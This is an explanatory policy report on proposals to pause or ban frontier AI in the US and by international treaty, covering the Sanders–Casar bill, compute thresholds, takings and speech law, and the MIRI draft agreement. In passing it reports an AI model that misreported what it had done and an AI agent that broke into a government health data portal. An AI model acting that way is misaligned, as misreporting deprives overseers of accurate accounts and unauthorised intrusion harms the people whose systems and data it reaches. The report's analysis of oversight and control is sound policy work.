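Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats are four short. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. At least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to vote for the override.

Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence as a winner-take-all race, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, as The Standard noted.

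Without the president's support, a Democratic Congress can still summon executives, demand documents and hold hearings. It can also attach conditions to the budget and defence bills that the government needs each year. Trump could veto those bills too, but with more serious consequences, so they are the most likely route for a modest restriction. States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. A state can refuse permits for new buildings, but that wouldn't stop a developer from training its next model elsewhere.

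A future US president who favoured a halt couldn't simply order one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president can interpret existing statutes broadly, but the next president can revoke any resulting order. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

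### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both bills went to committee and will lapse when Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, wants her party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in charge.

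The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their past statements. It cites Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. Some employees of frontier developers, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

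The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The first part of the definition was originally broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published in early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale met that description. In the version introduced three weeks later, this part covers systems that exceed people in most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release reprinted by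 the Orlando Advocate.

**Precursors.** Another clause covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call listed the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this clause as a ban, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the clause is a ban, it could affect existing products more than the ban on superintelligence itself, because today's models can already deceive people. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes misreported what it had done.

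The bill would pause work on "advanced AI systems" as soon as it became law. These are systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of a new department would adjust each year. Until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public, The Standard reported.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. That could easily take more than a year. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. The condition also gives the president a lot of control over the length of the pause. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write lenient rules.

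The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before deployment. The department could inspect models and order a developer to disconnect one from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

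Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, company decision-makers and independent individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some offenders could be banned from the industry for ten years. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer could be convicted without intending to build a superintelligence. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved in a violation. They could also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and cancellation of the company's charter. This would be an unusual federal power because American companies normally get their charters from a state, but there is a precedent in banking, where federal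 regulators have been able since 1992 to close a nationally chartered bank after a conviction for money laundering.

The definition of superintelligence may be too vague to support prison sentences. Criminal laws must tell people in advance what they forbid, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for failing to do so. A developer can't know before training whether a model will exceed people in most domains, and experts may disagree even afterwards. A court would find the pause much easier to enforce than the permanent ban, because a developer can count operations before a run begins.

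### What a threshold of 10²⁵ would catch

For most language models, a simple formula gives the computation used in pretraining:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

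| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The threshold is therefore slightly below the computation used to train a model from 2023. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and it would almost certainly cover the American developers' current flagships. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly released models of its time but used a third of the permitted computation, because it activates 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

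Existing products would stay on sale, since the pause covers deployment only of systems that are not yet public. But their developers could not fine-tune them (train them a little further, usually on a narrow set of examples), which is one way they correct faults, including safety faults. If someone found a way to get weapons advice out of a released model during the pause, its developer could add a filter but could not retrain the model or replace it with a safer successor. Hospitals or law firms that fine-tune a large model for their own use would also have to stop. So would anyone in the United States fine-tuning a downloaded copy of the largest Llama 3.1, though the government would struggle to detect it. An exemption for safety repairs would let developers correct dangerous faults, but it would also give them a reason to describe capability work as repair.

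The pause would allow most research to continue. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 100,000 would take about three days. A large developer could therefore run an experiment just under the limit every three days throughout the pause. The smaller experiments that already take up most research computing could go on, and developers could train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

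### Narrower laws and the European Union's powers

Sanders had already proposed a halt on building data centres rather than on training runs. His AI Data Center Moratorium Act of 25 March (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Developers could keep training on the chips they have, so the moratorium would do little at first and more each year as they ran short of computing power. It is easier to enforce than a ban on training, since a construction site is hard to hide, and it better fits what voters said in November.

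The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would not halt any AI programme. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to expand safety-incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, so she may have to proceed without him. The bill would still help a later Congress that wanted to order a halt, because lawmakers cannot regulate automated research well unless developers are required to tell them how much of it they do.

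Dario Amodei's legislative principles include a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with research on its successors. This would slow the feedback from one model to the next without stopping any training run. Its weak point is the word "new", because developers update their models all the time by further post-training. If every update restarts the wait, no current model ever becomes available for research. If updates don't count, a developer can turn last year's model into a much stronger one and use it at once. A workable law would need some measure of how much a model may improve before it counts as new.

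The European Union's AI Act already uses the same threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

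The Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could use these powers to keep Europeans from using a model but not to stop a company from training it. Losing European customers would hurt a developer that needs revenue to pay for its next training run. It would matter less to a developer that intended to use its best model internally, and internal use is where the risk from recursive self-improvement lies.

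### The objections

The most common objection to the Sanders–Casar bill is that the United States would be stopping alone. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese companies at six to twelve months at most, and the pause would probably last longer than that. The bill directs the government to seek agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the pause would begin whether or not other countries agreed. A law could avoid a unilateral pause by taking effect only once other countries adopt similar limits, but any one of those countries could then keep it from taking effect.

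The Trump administration prefers cooperation. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House accord of September is also voluntary. Casar replied that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Google has been slow to disclose its own incidents, which somewhat supports his argument.

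The Data Center Coalition said that a construction moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost billions in local tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition represents the companies that would lose business, and data centres employ far more people during construction than afterwards. But a national moratorium would certainly end many construction jobs.

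Some people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Developers and their investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on work that a halt would interrupt, so they would sue. But American courts have rarely awarded compensation when the government bans a use of property as dangerous.

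The classic case is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina in 1877, when making beer was legal. Kansas prohibited alcohol a few years later. The brewery had been worth $10,000 but was now worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because the state had only forbidden a use that the legislature considered harmful to the public. Mugler still owned the building and could use it for lawful purposes.

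Later courts made the rule less absolute. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court said that a regulation which goes "too far" counts as a taking. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) set out what judges should weigh:

- how much the owner loses
- how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
- whether the government's action resembles a physical seizure or a general adjustment of rights for the common good.

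A developer could still use its chips to serve customers, which would reduce its loss from a halt. Its expectations are harder to judge. Developers have warned for years that their products might be dangerous and promised to stop if they became so, which makes it difficult to claim that a halt was unforeseeable. But the federal government has urged them to build quickly and ruled out licensing by executive order, and they could argue that they invested in reliance on that.

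Different kinds of halt would fare differently in court.

| Measure | A close precedent | Would the government probably owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on training | *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958): a wartime order closed gold mines to free workers and equipment, and the owners got nothing | No, though a long pause is riskier |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | *Mugler* | No; nobody yet owns one |
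| An order to destroy weights | *Miller v. Schoene* (1928): Virginia had healthy-looking cedars cut down because they carried a disease of apple trees | No, if the danger is real |
| Government seizure of weights or chips for its own use | *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015): growers had to hand over part of their raisin crop | Yes |
| Disclosure of trade secrets given to a regulator in confidence | *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984): the government used a company's pesticide data after promising secrecy | Yes |

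The length of a pause matters under *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but added that moratoria of more than a year may deserve special scepticism. A pause that lasts until a department is "fully staffed" could last longer than that. Congress would reduce the risk of a taking by writing a fixed end date into the law.

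Owners of movable property, including chips and model weights, have a weaker claim to compensation than owners of land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court required compensation when a rule leaves land with no economic use, but said that people who hold movable property for commercial purposes should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

The bill's forfeiture clause is a punishment, so the rules on takings would not normally apply to it. A court could still refuse to enforce a forfeiture that was grossly out of proportion to the offence, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998).

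Even if the government owed no compensation, somebody would bear the loss from a halt. A law against training might not release developers from their hardware rental contracts, since they could still legally use the chips for other work. Lenders, landlords and chip suppliers would depend on developers earning enough from customers to keep paying them. Congress may therefore choose to pay some compensation, to win votes or prevent a financial crisis.

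### Is training a model protected speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and software can count as speech. The issue came up in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption programs as weapons that needed an export licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that a model's weights are code, that its answers are speech and that a ban on training is a ban on producing speech.

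A serious weakness of the argument is that code also makes machines do things, and the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function. Weights look more functional than source code, because no person can learn an idea by reading a file of billions of numbers. A limit on operations also helps the government's case because it applies regardless of what the model later outputs. A ban on models that can "deceive" people is more vulnerable, because it depends partly on the content of their output.

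The law is unsettled on whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech.

A rule against publishing research would be much harder to defend in court. American judges almost never allow the government to block publication in advance. In a rare exception in 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. The Sanders–Casar pause restricts computation and deployment, and nothing in the published summaries would stop researchers from writing papers. That makes the pause easier to defend, but training methods would keep spreading while it was in force.

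### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany has taken its whole nuclear power industry through most of these stages. In June 2000, Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce. The caps totalled 2,623 terawatt-hours, which corresponded to a working life of about 32 years per reactor. Companies could transfer unused amounts from one reactor to another.

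In 2010, Angela Merkel's new coalition reversed course and extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years, and some companies began investing on that basis. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. Within days, Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest German reactors off the grid for three months. An eighth, already out of service, never restarted. On 30 June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to cancel the extension and give every remaining reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022.

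The litigation lasted ten years. The emergency order was legally weaker than the phase-out law. German courts found that the authorities in the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully in closing the Biblis plant, partly because they had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the phase-out law was largely constitutional. The court held that the phase-out was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired anything, reasoning close to the American distinction between *Mugler* and *Horne*.

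But the court did require compensation for two losses. The first was money the companies had invested between the extension and the Fukushima disaster because the government had encouraged them to. The second was electricity that the 2002 law had promised to RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall, but that they could no longer use. In 2020, the same court rejected Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. In return, Vattenfall dropped a separate claim for several billion euros that it had brought before an international tribunal under an energy investment treaty.

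The closures were delayed again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies. Olaf Scholz's government kept the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, and they shut down on 15 April 2023, nearly 23 years after the first agreement.

An American halt to frontier AI would be easier to evade than Germany's nuclear phase-out. Germany knew where every reactor was, and no company could move one abroad or copy it. Germany could also buy electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors, and it lost no strategic race by closing its plants. A reactor produces much the same amount of power each year, so a fixed allowance of electricity brings its life to a predictable end. A fixed allowance of training computation would not limit AI in the same way, because training methods keep improving and the same computation would produce more capable models.

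The German payments were modest, totalling less than OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. They arose largely because the government changed course. It owed money for the quantities it had promised in 2002 and the investment it had encouraged in 2010, and very little for the closures themselves. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill could create a similar liability. A company that spent billions on a training run after the new department had approved its plan would have a much stronger claim against a later ban than any developer has today.

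## Agreements between states to stop or slow development

A country that halts frontier AI alone may lose a strategic race, a risk Germany did not face when it closed its reactors. People who want a long halt therefore usually want states to agree on it. Their proposals range from stopping progress for decades to limiting the electricity that new data centres can draw. The United States and China began talks on AI in 2026, but neither government has publicly offered to limit training.

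### The MIRI draft

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text of 15 articles. The researchers estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so they want every country to join.

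Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it, and could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that supervises training and chips. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, while China claims the island as its territory. Taiwan would accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

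The limits on training depend on the number of operations in a run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
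| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ |

The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ban's lower threshold. Their owners could keep running them but do little to improve them. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a model could do or what its developer intended.

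Members would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility and enter it in a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners.

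Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, the chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that needs approval, but training a banned one would take years.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. An international office would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. American courts might well strike down the ban on publishing, since they rarely let the government block publication in advance. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

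States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but that promise would not bind non-members, some of which could have nuclear weapons. A member that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

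Scher and colleagues describe one way to reach the agreement in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
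3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence with the resulting safeguards.

The paper acknowledges that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Leaving chips in existence also shortens the breakout time, which is how long a stopped programme would need to produce a prohibited result after resuming. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, breakout could take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

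The draft mainly restricts training because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. It acknowledges that models with this ability would also require controls on inference, which are more intrusive. By late 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, so an agreement signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

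### Slowing down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, released a plan in 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group wants the major powers to agree on a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries develop AI openly, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, says companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Under the plan, the last stage of development before superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

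This openness is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach, which prohibits publishing some research. Openness would let outsiders check each company's work and stop any one company from getting far ahead. States outside the agreement would also learn the methods, so the plan depends even more than MIRI's on controlling chips.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, proposes a simpler agreement, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. Other countries could join and build enough to serve their own people. The post argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of computing power. A cap would also give customers time to adopt what existing models can do, so that revenue could catch up with investment. The post concedes that a slowdown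 would probably cause the stock market to fall, but argues that a fall now would be better than a worse one later.

| | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Data-centre cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states would limit | Training, chips and research | The pace of development | New data-centre power |
| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | Until 2040 | Not specified |
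| Status of frontier training | Banned | Continues slowly and openly | Continues on existing capacity |

A cap on new construction would leave developers' existing capacity available, and gigawatts only loosely measure what they can do with it. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 could power about 1.4 million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of servers and cooling. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a month, over a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

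A cap on developers' electrical power would still slow progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as productive each year, effective computation grows about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3). If developers can add no power but can replace their chips with ones that do 40% more work per watt each year, it grows 4.2-fold (1.4 × 3). A thousandfold increase then takes 4.8 years instead of 2.7. The cap would not stop development, but it would require much less intrusive inspection than MIRI wants.

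### Why a fixed threshold wears away

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year. If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

A fixed threshold therefore lets through runs that are effectively *g*ᵗ times larger. It has lost a factor of ten when *g*ᵗ = 10, which happens after

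*t* = ln(10) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues set *g* to 3, a value from a 2024 study of language models. The higher values below show the effect of faster progress, which is plausible if AI does more of the research.

| Annual factor *g* | Years for a threshold to lose a factor of ten | Years until a run that takes 10²⁷ today fits under 10²⁴ | Where a limit of 10²⁴ must be after three years to block the same capability |
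|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress at *g* = 3. Inspectors might get little warning of another such invention.

One response is to keep lowering the threshold. It would have to halve about every seven and a half months at *g* = 3, and every three months at *g* = 16. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, so either the United States or China could block any lasting reduction. The members would formally review the whole agreement only every three years. At *g* = 3, a threshold left unchanged for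 that long would be 27 times too high.

Lower thresholds also affect more people. At *g* = 6, the ban would have to extend below 10²² operations within three years and cover runs that the draft lets anyone carry out without permission. The size limit for unregistered clusters would also have to shrink. At *g* = 3, it would fall from sixteen H100s to 1.6 after about two years, and ordinary computers would eventually exceed it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

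The other response is to reduce *g*, which is the purpose of the research restrictions. If they cut it from 3 to 1.2, a threshold would take 12.6 years to lose a factor of ten. For a halt lasting until 2040, *g* would have to stay below about 1.18 to keep the loss within that factor. If *g* stayed at 3 for those 14 years, the loss would be a factor of almost five million. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then have to fall to about 2 × 10¹⁷, which a single H100 performs in nine minutes. The trend is unlikely to continue for that long, but a long halt clearly cannot rely on computing limits alone.

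Nobody knows whether a ban could reduce *g* that much. A good idea may need only a few people and small experiments, and existing models can help with both. But some improvements are useful only in very large models, and researchers who could not train such models would have trouble finding them. The list of approved methods would also help, because inspectors would reject the unfamiliar code if somebody used a secret discovery in a monitored run. The discovery would mainly help somebody already prepared to train in secret.

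### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Their negotiating teams had already discussed AI alongside trade, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Trump's government calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording but continued to use "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

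The White House did not say in its announcement when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He said one likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already reported a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

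On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

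The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The military commitment has a precedent in the two countries' 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. By 21 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

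These results match parts of the first two stages in the MIRI scenario. Stage three, in which the two countries negotiate limits on training, conflicts with the stated American position. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed any global regulation that could restrain the technology at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

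China's position is easier to reconcile with an agreement, but states can coordinate on safety without capping or halting development. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Beijing aimed to keep talking and draw matters out at this year's summits, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a Washington foreign-policy audience that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to think it can catch up. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

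### Would a rational state sign?

Supporters of a halt argue that a government should sign even if it cares only about its own country. The danger is shared, serious cheating is detectable, and the losses are tolerable. These claims fit into one inequality. A state gains by signing if

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *q* × *E* + *F*.

On the left, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the race continues, *r* is the chance of one under the agreement, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. On the right, *q* is the chance that a rival cheats and isn't caught in time, *E* is the strategic loss if that happens, and *F* is the value of the AI that the state gives up.

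Suppose *L* is 100, *p* is 10% and *r* is 2%, so the left side is 8. If *q* is 10%, *E* is 30 and *F* is 2, the right side is 5 and the state should sign. It should refuse if it puts *p* at only 5%, which lowers the left side to 3, or if poor inspections raise *q* to 30%, which raises the right side to 11. The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments could agree about the value of AI and still disagree about signing.

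Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, and that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Trump evidently puts the danger much lower. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Expert estimates are also only opinions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, so most gave less.

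A government can reject the extinction argument and still fear mass unemployment, new biological weapons or a destabilised nuclear balance, so more governments might sign an agreement. But a government that mainly fears a rival's superintelligence has a reason to race as well as a reason to sign, and it will prefer to race if it expects to win. McGuire's remark suggests that both governments think they can win.

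A state could cheat by hiding data centres. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find those with as few as 10,000 H100s, but clusters of under 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sceptics can answer that a rival could divide its chips among many small sites or wait until better methods make a small cluster sufficient. A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors from a facility with 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

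Supporters reply that inspectors only need to find a dangerous project before it succeeds, not every chip. A project of that size needs many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, and a large facility is easy to bomb once its owner has openly broken the agreement. This argument is persuasive while dangerous models need thousands of chips, but it gets weaker as *g* reduces that number. The case that cheating can be detected therefore depends on the research restrictions working.

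The loss to each state under the MIRI draft may be tolerable, because everyone could go on using existing models and no rival could lawfully train better ones. Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, objects that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. That could happen only if the halt failed, so this part of his objection is mainly a doubt about verification, and better inspections should weaken it.

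The draft normally allows members to sell chips to one another, so the United States would have to reverse the export controls it has just tightened. Even with perfect inspections, China could then build up its stock of chips during the halt and start from a much stronger position if the agreement ended. The council could limit chip production, but only if China agreed. The clause allowing these sales may be Washington's largest concession in the agreement, and negotiators could change it without affecting the rest of the halt.

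A halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and inspections could help governments watch and control researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing development would be worse for liberty, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is convincing if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

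### The battleship holiday

States have agreed to numerical limits on a strategic technology before. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building new ships of either type for ten years. The treaty named the ships each navy would scrap, and the signatories destroyed dozens of existing or half-built vessels.

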